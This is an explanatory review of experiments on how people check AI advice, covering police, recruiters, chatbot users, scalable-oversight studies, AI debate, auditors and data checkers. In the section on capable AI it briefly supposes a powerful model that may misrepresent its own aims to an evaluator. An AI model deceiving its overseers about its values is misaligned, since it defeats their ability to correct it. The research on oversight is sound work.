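Selten and colleagues tested whether police officers trust an AI more when it supports their professional judgement. They sent an online survey to about 400 Dutch officers in 2021, and 124 completed at least one of three scenarios, giving 294 responses. The scenarios described a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, the officer chose between two places to intercept the suspects. A mock AI recommended one of the two places, sometimes with an explanation.

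The researchers had interviewed police officers beforehand to learn which location they would usually favour. For the cash machine robbery, officers favoured the location near a highway, because such robbers almost always escape in fast cars. The AI recommended either this location or the other one at random. The table shows the officers' average trust in the recommendation, on a scale from 1 to 7.

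| Recommendation | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Matched usual police judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Went against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

On average, officers trusted recommendations that matched their own judgment 0.38 points more than the others, about a third of a standard deviation. The explanations had no significant effect. Average trust in the other recommendations was also above the midpoint of the scale, so Selten and colleagues overstate the result when they write that officers "only trust AI recommendations that confirm what they already thought".

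Part of the gap in trust in the recommendations may come from differences in officers' general trust in technology. Among responses to recommendations without explanations, those in the matching group came from officers who trusted technology somewhat more. That difference was less than 0.6 points, but the gap in trust in the recommendations was itself only 0.53, compared with 0.27 when explanations were given. The researchers think the imbalance in general trust mattered little and may have been an effect of the recommendations themselves.

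Officers were slightly more likely to follow a recommendation they trusted more. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following the AI, so an extra 0.38 points would raise a 60% chance to about 62%. The study originally included a group that received no recommendation, which could have shown where officers would choose to go without the AI, but Selten and colleagues left it out of their analysis because it did not bear on their hypotheses.

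The researchers interpret the trust gap as confirmation bias. But officers know from training and experience how robbers tend to escape, and a recommendation that ignores this may well be worse. The scenarios had no correct answer, so they can't show whether the officers were too sceptical. The scenarios also gave officers little to investigate beyond a short description and a map, and the researchers did not measure how closely officers examined them.

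### Recruiters and lenders who correct AI unevenly

In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran a much larger experiment for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, to test whether human overseers correct discrimination by an AI. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, and published the results in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025).

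The applicants were real people who had earlier done two tasks. For the hiring scenario, they added up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes. For the lending scenario, they received a loan that grew in value and decided how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The generic AI used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the fair AI used neither.

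Each professional first stated which kinds of applicant they preferred and how much each characteristic mattered, then chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. About a third of the professionals had no AI, a third saw grades from the fair AI and a third saw grades from the generic AI. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done, so they had a reason to choose accurately.

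Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair AI no more than the generic one. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI, and with the generic AI they favoured men. Their oversight therefore did not remove the generic AI's bias, even though they often ignored its advice.

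The professionals would have done better by following either AI. In the hiring scenario with the generic AI, they chose applicants who had completed 60 sums on average, while the applicants the AI recommended had completed 65. Their choices without AI were no better than picking at random. The gain from following the AI is probably overstated, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants. Still, the professionals had little reason to reject so much of the advice.

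*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the experiment, concludes that people overrode the fair AI to favour applicants they preferred, and followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. But it also reports that preferences about gender and nationality influenced choices by about the same amount with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI.

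Both findings can be true. Suppose a recruiter working alone chooses her preferred type of applicant 60% of the time, and an AI's recommendation makes her 5 percentage points more likely to choose the recommended applicant. She will follow the AI 65% of the time when it recommends her preferred type and 45% of the time when it recommends the other. Her adherence looks selective even though the AI influences her equally in both cases.

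If she is instead swayed only by advice she likes, and the AI recommends her preferred type half the time, raising her chance of choosing it from 60% to 70% in those cases, she will choose it in 65% of all cases. Her preferences would then appear to matter more with AI than without it. Gaudeul and colleagues found no such increase in more than 5,500 choices per group. Their data suggest that the professionals brought their usual biases to decisions with AI, rather than being especially receptive to advice that matched those biases. The study could still have missed a small difference.

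In another hiring experiment, people followed biased advice much more closely. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes University of Washington research in which participants chose three of five candidates to interview in each of four rounds. Four of the candidates had equal credentials, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. The first round had no AI, and the others had simulated recommendations with no, moderate or severe bias. Participants' choices reflected the bias in the recommendations. This may be because the equally qualified candidates gave them little basis for disagreeing with the AI, whereas the applicants in the European study also differed in income, education and interview scores.

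Awareness of stereotypes may help some reviewers resist a biased AI. Gaudeul and colleagues cite an experiment by Jussupow and colleagues (2021) in which only evaluators who were aware of gender stereotypes in society relied less on a gender-biased AI. But awareness may not be enough if a reviewer thinks her employer wants the biased result. Thirteen of the professionals in the European study also took part in interviews or workshops, and they generally put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. A reviewer can therefore welcome a verdict because it suits the organisation, even if she has no personal preference.

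### Separating wishes from expectations

The preferences that Gaudeul and colleagues recorded could have been wishes, expectations or both. A lender paid according to how much an applicant repays may say she prefers applicants with high incomes only because she expects them to repay more. But Germans and Italians each tended to prefer their own nationality, and they can't both have been right about which would perform better. This suggests that loyalty played a part, although people may also sincerely overestimate their own group.

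A stereotype is different again, because someone may believe it about a group without wanting it to be true. An official could expect a minority teacher to perform poorly and still hope to be wrong. If she followed a negative prediction without checking it, the cause would be her expectation. The studies covered here differ in what a conclusion matched, such as a wish or a stereotype, and in whether researchers measured how people checked it.

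| Research | What the conclusion matched | What was measured |
|---|---|---|
| Ditto and Lopez | A wish, and often an expectation | Checking: waiting, repeated tests and cards turned over |
| Lord and colleagues | An opinion | Acceptance: ratings of evidence |
| Edwards and Smith | A belief | Checking: time spent on arguments |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | A stereotype | Acceptance: decisions after advice |
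| Selten and colleagues | Usual police judgement | Acceptance: trust and choice of location |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Stated preferences | Acceptance: choice of applicant |

The two sets of experiments that measured checking did not involve AI, and the three on algorithmic or AI advice measured only acceptance. The acceptance results could mean that reviewers checked unwelcome verdicts more carefully, or that they checked nothing and chose what they would have chosen anyway.

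An experiment could separate wishes from expectations by giving reviewers different stakes in the same cases. For example, researchers could ask loan officers to review identical applications with identical AI verdicts, paying half the officers a bonus for each approval and the other half for each refusal. Random assignment would make the two groups' expectations similar at the start. If each group opened fewer documents when the AI recommended the decision that earned them a bonus, the difference would be due to what they wanted. The researchers would also need a group that reviewed the applications without AI, because a bonus could change how carefully people read an application even without a verdict.

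## Looking for evidence after seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer can spend a long time checking an AI's answer in a way that would rarely prove it wrong. Suppose a trainee lawyer asks an AI whether a court would accept a witness's out-of-court statement, and the AI answers that an exception to the hearsay rule applies. She searches for "hearsay exceptions", opens a list of them and finds one that seems to fit. She has spent 20 minutes and read several sources, so she would score highly on most measures of scrutiny, but she never looked for a reason to exclude the statement.

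She took her search terms from the AI's answer, and these determined which pages she saw. She opened the page that looked most relevant to the answer, and where the wording of the exception was unclear, she read it as covering her case. Another 20 minutes of searching and reading this way would probably have given her more support for the answer without making her much more likely to find an error.

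### How beliefs shape a search

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of how people look things up. In one, 713 people named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, rated how healthy they thought it was and wrote a search term. The healthier they thought it was, the more likely they were to write a term about benefits rather than risks (a correlation of 0.34). Only 8% said they had meant to confirm what they believed, and the pattern remained when they were excluded.

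People's search terms affected what they concluded. Students assigned to search for the benefits of caffeine were more likely to choose a caffeinated drink afterwards than those assigned to search for its risks (52% compared with 36%). ChatGPT's answers to one-sided questions also shifted beliefs towards the side the question favoured, even though the answers mentioned the other side.

Among 130 people who looked up caffeine, those who did a second search stayed at least as close to their original beliefs as those who searched once. Broader search results did change people's beliefs, and people found them just as useful and relevant as narrower ones.

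A reviewer who checks an AI's answer by searching for words copied from it may be more likely to find unreliable sources. *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) found that searching online to check false news stories increased belief in them by about 20%, mainly among people whose searches returned low-quality sources. Scientific American's *How Search Engines Boost Misinformation* gives an example from the study, an article claiming that the US faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included that phrase, 63% returned unreliable sources, while none of the searches without the word "engineered" did. People who searched for the phrase may have differed from the others, but few reliable sources would use it.

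### One-sided questions to a chatbot

People seem to ask more one-sided questions when they search by chatting with an AI. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked 115 people to research a controversial topic, such as student loan forgiveness, with either a conventional search engine or a chatbot based on GPT-4. Both systems used the same balanced collection of documents. The researchers scored each person's queries as the percentage that favoured the person's existing view minus the percentage that went against it. Someone who asked three favourable questions and two unfavourable ones would score 20%.

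The average score was 1.5% with the search engine and 15 to 16% with the chatbot, whether or not the chatbot linked to its sources. Search engine users were probably less even-handed than their low score suggests, because they also chose which results to open. On average, they opened 4.5 articles that supported their view and 3.3 that opposed it.

In a second experiment, some people used a chatbot that shared their view and others used one that opposed it. The average score was 42.9% with the agreeing chatbot and 15.6% with a neutral one. The opposing chatbot barely improved on the neutral one, at 12.3%. People did not rate the agreeing chatbot as significantly more biased in their favour than the neutral one, so they may not have noticed that it was encouraging them.

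This is unusually direct evidence that an AI's agreement changes how people look for information, because the researchers measured people's actual queries and assigned the chatbots at random. But the participants were preparing to write a short essay, not checking a verdict. Some of their one-sided queries may also have been replies to what the chatbot had just told them. For example, one person seemed to be accepting an offer when they wrote "Yeah, give me that information please" before asking for arguments in favour of sanctuary cities.

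The evidence on longer exchanges is thinner. *Confirmation Bias in Human-AI Interactions* (Hinduja, Ebel and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary results in which confirmation bias persisted when people worked with an AI, and guidance on writing prompts made no significant difference. In *Exploring the Effects of User Trust in Generative AI on Decision-Making* (Kamada, Takahashi and colleagues), 12 students judged ten loan applications alone and then again after consulting ChatGPT. They were right 54.2% of the time before and 53.3% afterwards. The researchers partly blame confirmation bias, but ChatGPT was right only 49.2% of the time, so even someone who used its advice well would have gained little from it.

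### Questioning the model about its own answer

Scalable oversight is the study of how people, or weaker AI systems, can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In an influential experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who could question a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either people or the model did alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

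Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and doubted this explanation. The shorter 2026 version of their study reports that, on a test of factual knowledge, people who ended up with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. Accuracy was highest among people who asked it nothing. The pattern also appeared in a replication with a stronger model, but not in a separate task about long stories that people didn't have time to finish reading.

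Longer conversations didn't necessarily mislead anyone, since people tend to ask more about questions they find hard. But the pattern fits a simple strategy of giving your own answer when you know it and accepting the model's when you don't. If the person and the model know different things, this strategy can beat either one alone, even if the person can't tell when the model is wrong. The advantage shrinks as models come to know most of what the person knows.

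Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions that few participants could answer unaided, about medicine, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an artificial language. Each of 192 people answered four two-choice questions, first alone and then after questioning GPT-3.5, typically for about seven minutes. They knew the model was usually but not always right, and they were not allowed to look anything up. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on three of each person's four.

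Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by always accepting its original answer. They gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong, but their overall score implies they gave a wrong answer in about 100 of the 576 cases where it was right.

Even the 72 successes did not all come from good checking. In 20, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants caught it contradicting itself, worked out the answer from information it gave them, or both. A model that made the same mistake consistently would be harder to catch this way.

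Half the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. This made them less ready to follow the model. On average, the odds they gave its answer roughly tripled, compared with a fivefold increase among people who had not read the arguments. They were also more accurate when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this analysis.

But across all the questions, the arguments did not reliably improve accuracy, and people who read them gave less accurate probabilities than those who didn't. Their average Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily, was 0.376, compared with 0.329 for those who hadn't read the arguments (lower is better). Recchia and colleagues point out that the people without the arguments deferred more to a model that was right three quarters of the time. The same deference would have led to more mistakes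 with a less reliable model.

Showing people an alternative answer may not be enough to help them catch an AI's mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two candidate answers on questions where its confidence was low. They adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Seeing the two candidates improved their accuracy when the model was right but made no meaningful difference when it was wrong.

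### Researching the answer online

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and better sources. They paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question to work through 48 questions on the same subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and estimated again. They then researched online for about 20 minutes, without other AI tools, and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the questions and wrong on 12. Half the participants also received six AI-written questions to guide their research.

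After the research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Their confidence rose less when it was wrong, so the research was of some use. In the group without the guiding questions, research about doubled the odds that people gave to the correct answer, averaged over all 48 questions. But that average includes 12 questions where GPT-4 had misled people, and on those the research made them more confident in the wrong answer. Final accuracy was 74% without the guiding questions and 73% with them, about the same as GPT-4's own.

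The last 39 participants could earn an extra $15 for every correct answer, but they too became more confident in wrong answers after research. The guiding questions did not help much either, perhaps because experts judged only 39% of them likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

Many participants took a failure to find contrary evidence as support for GPT-4's answer. One, who had accepted a wrong answer about hearsay, wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Finding nothing can justify more confidence, but how much more depends on how likely the search was to find an error. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time and a search never turns up false evidence against a right answer. Finding nothing should raise a person's confidence from 75% to 97% if the search exposes 90% of wrong answers, but only to 79% if it exposes 20% of them.

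Checking an answer's supporting claims can also reassure people too much. GPT-4's answers contained many statements, and a wrong answer could include several true ones. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have become more confident whenever they found support for any statement in an answer. A person checking a Lojban translation might confirm five words out of six and feel almost certain, even though the sixth word makes the translation wrong.

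Recchia and colleagues interpret the growing confidence in wrong answers as confirmation bias. But some of it might have occurred even if people had never seen GPT-4's answer. These questions may have been hard to research, with the most accessible web pages supporting the wrong option. GPT-4 learned from large amounts of similar text, so it and someone searching online could tend to make the same mistakes.

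Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answers, and their average accuracy was 73%. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, but two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show that people do just as well without the AI's answer. With a larger group, researchers could estimate how much of the problem came from seeing the AI's answer by comparing how often people with and without it ended up wrong on the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong.

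### Hearing one AI or two

A debate between two AIs is meant to supply contrary evidence that a reviewer might not look for. Each AI argues for a different answer, and a person judges which is right. Researchers often compare this with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer they assign to it. They usually assign the right answer half the time.

Early results were mixed. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after advice from one person. When AIs took these roles, judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after advice from a single AI. The AI debaters of the time quoted less evidence than people did, and the AI adviser was bad at arguing for wrong answers.

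In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested judges with strong prior beliefs. The judges, 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, said whether specific claims were true, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser over three rounds, and then answered again. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser.

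The results for the single adviser show what happened when it agreed or disagreed with the judge's first answer.

| Judge's first answer | Adviser's position | Sessions | Judge kept the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Agreed | 135 | 90% |
| Wrong | Agreed | 90 | 81% |
| Wrong | Disagreed | 83 | 25% |
| Right | Disagreed | 140 | 49% |

Judges corrected only 19% of the wrong answers that the adviser supported. In the debates, they corrected between a third and three fifths of their wrong answers, depending on their initial confidence. This comparison has some value, but it doesn't isolate the effect of agreement, because the debates also included an AI arguing for the right answer.

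Judges switched to the adviser's side in about 60% of the sessions in which it disagreed with them, although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement frequently triggered resistance. The judges abandoned about 71 right answers because a wrong adviser persuaded them to, so their readiness to change their minds limited their accuracy at least as much as stubbornness did.

The single adviser also left judges with less accurate confidence than debate did. Their Brier scores averaged 0.335 with the adviser and 0.231 with debate. Among judges with mainstream views who stayed wrong, confidence rose about twice as much with the adviser as with debate.

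The experiment compared debate with a weak alternative, an adviser that was right only about half the time. Anyone who always followed it would have done no better than chance, and a company would not use such an adviser in practice. If an AI chose its own answers and was right 90% of the time, people who simply accepted them would do much better than the 70% that judges achieved after debates. Recchia and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should compare oversight methods with advice from an AI that argues for the answer it selects as correct. They knew of no published method that had beaten this baseline with human judges and a leading model.

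*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison between debate and an assigned adviser, using a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The experiments involved 507 people and covered little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the people in each condition started with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy on specific claims rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a conversation with a single adviser.

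The improvement after debate is less impressive than it looks because the debate group started below 50% accuracy and could have gained almost nine points just by guessing the second time. The percentages also imply that the groups had only about 90 and 80 people, too few to rule out chance as the cause of the nine-point difference in final accuracy. Still, the result agrees with Rahman and colleagues' finding that hearing both sides helps people more than hearing one assigned side.

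Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges, which could replace human reviewers when there are too many answers for people to check. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after debates. With a true belief, it rose from 91% to 93%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 4% to 20%, but it was still wrong most of the time. An AI reviewer can therefore have the same difficulty as a person in giving up an initial belief.

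### When the AI knows more than its reviewer

People who assess highly capable AI systems usually have good reason to expect them to be right. Because they can often guess a system's answer, they may expect it to be right before they see it. Recchia and colleagues call this an "implicit consultancy effect". Their example is an evaluator who must decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share human values. The evaluator knows the model is usually accurate, and may work for a company that hopes the claim is true. Hiding the model's answer would not remove either influence.

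A model's success on medical questions gives an evaluator some evidence about its next medical answer, but much less about whether it describes its own aims honestly. If she lets that record shape what she looks for and how she reads the results, she may think she has confirmed the model's honesty when she has mostly repeated her original expectation.

Overall accuracy becomes a poor measure of oversight as models improve. Suppose people use a model that is right 98% of the time, and they correct its errors and reject its right answers at the same rates as in the GPT-3.5 experiment. Out of 1,000 answers, they would correct about 8 of its 20 errors but replace about 175 right answers with wrong ones. In practice, they would probably defer more to a model this accurate. If they accepted all its answers, they would be right 98% of the time but catch none of its errors.

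To find out whether people are overseeing a model, researchers therefore need to measure how often those people reject its wrong answers and how often they reject its right ones. Recchia and colleagues also suggest showing evaluators the model's answer before testing an oversight method, to see whether the method still works when people already expect the model to be right. Their participants were non-experts using simple methods with models from 2023. Experts might find contrary evidence more easily, but newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, and people have more reason to trust them.

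## Auditors and data checkers

In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, the people who grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers were not experts, and nobody had required them to look for contrary evidence. External auditors check whether a company's financial statements contain serious errors or fraud. Looking for contrary evidence is part of their job, and they are not supposed to take the managers' word that the statements are accurate.

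Auditors have reasons to hope that a check finds nothing. The client's managers usually want them to accept the company's figures, and an exception means more work on an item that would otherwise be finished. In an NC State news release (2021), accounting professor Joe Brazel says that "skepticism isn't free". Following up a warning sign can push an audit over budget, strain relations with the client and delay other work, and most warning signs turn out to have innocent explanations. Brazel adds that auditors are sometimes punished for reasonable investigations that find nothing.

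Auditors also have reasons to be strict, since they can face lawsuits and penalties if they ignore evidence against a client. Auditing therefore shows how trained people treat welcome and unwelcome verdicts when mistakes in either direction can hurt them. Wishes and expectations are hard to separate fully here, because most of a client's transactions are in order, so an auditor who hopes for a clean result usually expects one too.

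### Flags, estimates and clean results

An auditor working by hand might test a sample of 25 transactions. Software can test every transaction and flag those that don't fit the usual pattern. *The effects of person-specific, task, and environmental factors on digital transformation* (Barr-Pulliam, Brown-Liburd and Munoko, 2022) describes an experiment in which a tool checked all of a client's sales and marked 5% as exceptions. If the client had made 100,000 sales, the auditors would have 5,000 exceptions, many of them false alarms. They could investigate every one, take a sample or start with those that look most serious.

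Software can also give auditors reason to question an estimate, such as the amount a company sets aside for customers who may never pay. In Deloitte's teaching case *Skeptical Lens* (2025), auditors find that customers are taking as long to pay as in earlier years, but the company has greatly increased this allowance. The two facts don't fit together, so the auditors need to find out why.

When the software flags a figure, an auditor might ask managers for an explanation, check that explanation against documents and, if the figure is wrong, propose an adjustment. A clean result gives her no particular item to investigate, but she still has to consider whether the test could have found an error. For example, the software can't flag invoices that the client left out of the file.

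ISA 540 (revised 2018), the international auditing standard on estimates, requires auditors to design their tests without favouring evidence that supports management's figure or excluding evidence that contradicts it. The US standard on audit evidence, AS 1105, counts both kinds of information as evidence. An auditor who asked managers to explain every item the software flagged, but never considered what it might have missed, would arguably follow the wording of these rules more closely than their purpose.

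### When the AI contradicts management

Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, tested how auditors respond when their own firm's AI contradicts a client. An earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the experiment in detail. The participants were 170 auditors from the largest accounting firms, with about four years' experience on average. They imagined auditing a bank whose managers, according to the audit firm's analysis, had set aside too little for bad loans, which would overstate the bank's earnings by $28 million.

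The case materials gave the auditors some reason to suspect the managers. The audit firm had examined three property price indices, while the bank had used only the two most aggressive. The managers were confident in their method and didn't want to change the figure.

The researchers told half the auditors that the firm's analysis came from human specialists, and the other half that it came from an AI called Amadeus. The analysis was otherwise identical. The researchers also varied how the managers had produced their estimate. Some auditors read that the bank had applied market data uniformly, and others that it had relied on its loan officers' judgement. The table shows the auditors' average proposed adjustment, in millions of dollars.

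| Managers' method | Human specialists contradict managers | AI contradicts managers |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officers' judgement | 22.1 | 19.9 |
| Uniform use of market data | 19.8 | 11.2 |

When the managers had used market data, auditors who heard from the AI proposed 40% of the full $28 million adjustment, compared with 71% for those who heard from human specialists. Auditors rated the managers' evidence as better when it came from the more structured method, regardless of whether the AI or human specialists had contradicted it. But this higher rating led to a smaller adjustment mainly when the AI had contradicted the managers. The researchers attribute this to algorithm aversion, the tendency to give a computer's advice less weight than the same advice from a person.

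The evidence that the managers' method mattered is weaker. The researchers excluded 29 people who had misidentified either the source of the analysis or the managers' method. With everyone included, the method's effect on the AI's disadvantage was no longer statistically significant. Excluding inattentive people is common, but doing so after the experiment can leave groups that are no longer comparable.

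Some auditors may also have had good reason to be cautious about the AI. Only 4% had used such a system on an audit. The auditors agreed that their firm considered it credible, but they may not have been convinced themselves. AI has since become more common in auditing. In a survey reported in Bloomberg Law's *Finance Executives Set High Bar as Outside Auditors Turn to AI* (2026), half of finance leaders said AI had improved the audit of their 2024 accounts. Auditors who use it regularly may respond differently.

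Auditors gave the AI's verdict less weight than the human specialists' verdict, though both were equally unwelcome. This shows that their response to bad news depended on its source. The experiment didn't test whether they also treat good and bad news differently, which would have required a version in which the AI supported the managers. The researchers also measured only the size of the adjustment, not how closely anyone checked the AI's analysis.

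Most later research still examines what makes auditors accept an AI's advice. *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) suggests that auditors use the source of evidence as a mental shortcut, particularly when they aren't thinking hard about its content. A study by Ulla and Commerford, described by Gies College of Business (2025), found that auditors' reliance on an algorithm depends partly on how a firm describes the algorithm's ability to adapt.

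Researchers have also studied how auditors feel about their own skills. According to the Illinois CPA Society (2026), highly experienced auditors ranked analytical thinking among their strongest skills and advanced data analytics and IT among their weakest. The researchers then asked them to write about the importance of either their strongest or weakest skills before they assessed a discount rate proposed by a client's managers. The researchers thought that reminding auditors of their strengths might help them use AI-supported advice more objectively (Gies College of Business, 2026). If so, some of auditors' resistance to AI may come from feeling that it threatens their standing, rather than from wanting to please a client.

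### Why auditors leave red flags alone

False alarms can make auditors less willing to follow up real warnings. *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions* (Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with practising auditors that varied how often a tool's red flags were false. Auditors were less sceptical when false alarms were more common. Consistently rewarding them for appropriate scepticism increased it, but not when the false-alarm rate was high. In a 2022 review, Barr-Pulliam, Brown-Liburd and Munoko describe this result more optimistically, writing that rewards can mitigate the effect of false alarms.

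The auditors' response could have been sensible. Suppose an investigation costs £2,000 and has an 80% chance of finding a misstatement if there is one, and missing it would cost £50,000. Investigating is worthwhile if more than 5% of flags are real. If 20% are real, each investigation gains £6,000 on average, but if only 2% are real, each one loses £1,200 on average. In the second case, an auditor would be right to ignore most flags, though she should still follow up any that looked especially serious.

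Even when a flag is worth investigating, an auditor may leave it alone because her team bears the cost of investigating, while investors may bear much of the losses from a missed fraud. Rewards could correct this, but in the three experiments that NC State describes, the first with 112 auditors, one-off rewards for costly scepticism backfired, while consistent support helped. According to NC State, Brazel and colleagues examined 19 possible reasons why some supervisors give such support and others don't, and found three that were strongly associated with it. One was the supervisor's ability to suspend judgement, and the other two concerned workplace culture.

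Barr-Pulliam and colleagues recommend adjusting tools to produce fewer false alarms. This should make auditors take flags more seriously, but it may also leave more errors unflagged. Suppose 100 of 100,000 transactions are misstated. A sensitive setting flags 5,000 transactions, including 90 of the misstated ones, so 1.8% of its flags are correct. A stricter setting flags 1,000, including 70 of the misstated ones, so 7% of its flags are correct, but 30 misstatements go unflagged instead of 10. Whether the stricter setting is better depends on how many flags on the longer list auditors would have followed up.

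Auditors also follow up fewer flags from tests that somebody else built. A 2025 experiment by Li, Gold, Brazel and Leiby gave 173 auditors a scenario in which a data test showed that a company's sales mostly matched its other financial data and industry trends. One section did not match, a possible sign of fraud. NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025) reports how many auditors said more work was needed and took the matter to their supervisor or the company's managers.

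| Who developed the test | Auditors who followed up the flag |
|---|---|
| The auditor | 54% |
| Somebody else | 26% |
| Somebody else, with a memo explaining its development | 34% |

The researchers attribute this to auditors feeling less ownership of a test they have inherited. In an earlier draft, *Inheriting vs. Developing Audit Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism*, Li, Brazel and colleagues note that such a test may come from a firm's central analytics team. AI tools will often come from there too, since few auditors could build one themselves.

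Brazel says that almost three quarters of the auditors with an inherited test "didn't even look" into the flag, which goes a little further than the result. Some may have considered the mismatch and made the poor judgement that it was harmless. The benefit of the memo is also uncertain from these percentages alone. If the three groups were about the same size, the memo's 8-point advantage represents only about five more auditors.

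The test in this scenario gave mostly reassuring results with one warning. That is probably closer to everyday auditing than a plain alarm, and it may have made the warning easier to dismiss. But every participant saw the same warning, so the experiment can't show how much the reassuring results contributed. It also doesn't show how ownership of a test affects scrutiny of a clean result. An auditor who built a test may know its weaknesses, or she may be too ready to believe it would have caught any fraud.

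### The missing experiments on clean results

The audit experiments described here tested how auditors respond to contradictions and warnings. None gave people a falsely clean result and measured how hard they checked it. The 2022 review concluded that research paid too little attention to how data tools affect auditors' judgement. The newer studies fill part of this gap, but they vary things such as who built the tool or how auditors feel about their skills, not whether the tool supports the client.

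The closest evidence on clean results concerns how outsiders judge auditors after a failure. The 2022 review describes an experiment by Lowe and colleagues (2021) in which potential jurors considered an audit that had missed a serious misstatement. They thought more about how the outcome could have been avoided when the auditors' tool had flagged the transactions involved. People who can easily imagine how a failure could have been avoided may be more inclined to blame somebody for it. An auditor worried about lawsuits may therefore have more to fear from ignoring a flag than from accepting a clean result with little checking.

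If so, legal pressure would lead auditors to do more work on flagged items, while budgets and clients would push them to do less. For clean results, all these pressures would favour doing less. This prediction is based on how people judge auditors, and confirming it would require an experiment on auditors' own behaviour.

*Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* cites regulators' 2017 warning that auditors might rely too heavily on advanced technology, as well as their criticism that auditors relied too little on human specialists. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of listed companies in the US, now treats an audit firm's use of AI as a possible reason for closer attention. Its *Illustrative Example of Modernized Inspection Report* lists AI use among the risk factors that shape an inspection, along with factors such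 as the complexity of the firm's clients and its past inspection results.

An inspection of a firm's use of AI could cover clean results as well as flags, depending on what the inspectors ask for. A written record of how the auditor resolved each flag is easy to inspect, but a clean result may leave only the software's output. Accounting Today's *The AI revolution in accounting is real. So is the new risk* gives a related warning that generative AI can write an equally confident memo whether its content is right or wrong, whereas a junior auditor may admit to being unsure. The article rates the evaluation of evidence and professional scepticism as critical risks when auditors use such systems.

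Inspectors' own attitudes may matter too. In an experiment by Emett and colleagues (2021), also described in the 2022 review, 60 audit partners and senior managers judged data tools to be lower in quality than traditional procedures because they thought automation involved less effort. In a second experiment, with 98 experienced auditors, this difference disappeared when participants first received a message emphasising how well an audit was carried out. Effort can mislead an inspector who uses it to measure quality, because an auditor can spend many hours on flags without learning anything about what the tool has missed.

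### Checking values extracted by an AI

Data checking provides some of the evidence that auditing lacks, because researchers can give people a mix of right and wrong values and count how many errors they catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) did this with 2,784 online workers in the US. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, such as a company's emissions from business travel and other indirect sources in 2020, and the worker had to say whether the value was correct.

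The researchers had chosen the values themselves and knew the right answers from earlier work by experts. In the first three tables, they made the AI's values all correct or all wrong to create a good or bad first impression. They then measured performance on the other seven, four of which had wrong values. They also varied whether people who rejected a value had to type in the right one, and whether the most accurate 10% would earn a £0.75 bonus on top of £1.95 for the task.

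The first impression made no meaningful difference. People who had just seen three wrong values caught about as many later errors as those who had seen three right ones. Lu and Yin, however, found that people's early experience with a model changed how much they relied on it. One likely reason for the difference is that Beck and colleagues' workers could check each value against the source table, while Lu and Yin's participants, who were predicting the outcomes of speed dates, had little to go on except the model's record. Alternatively, the workers may not have noticed that the first three values were wrong.

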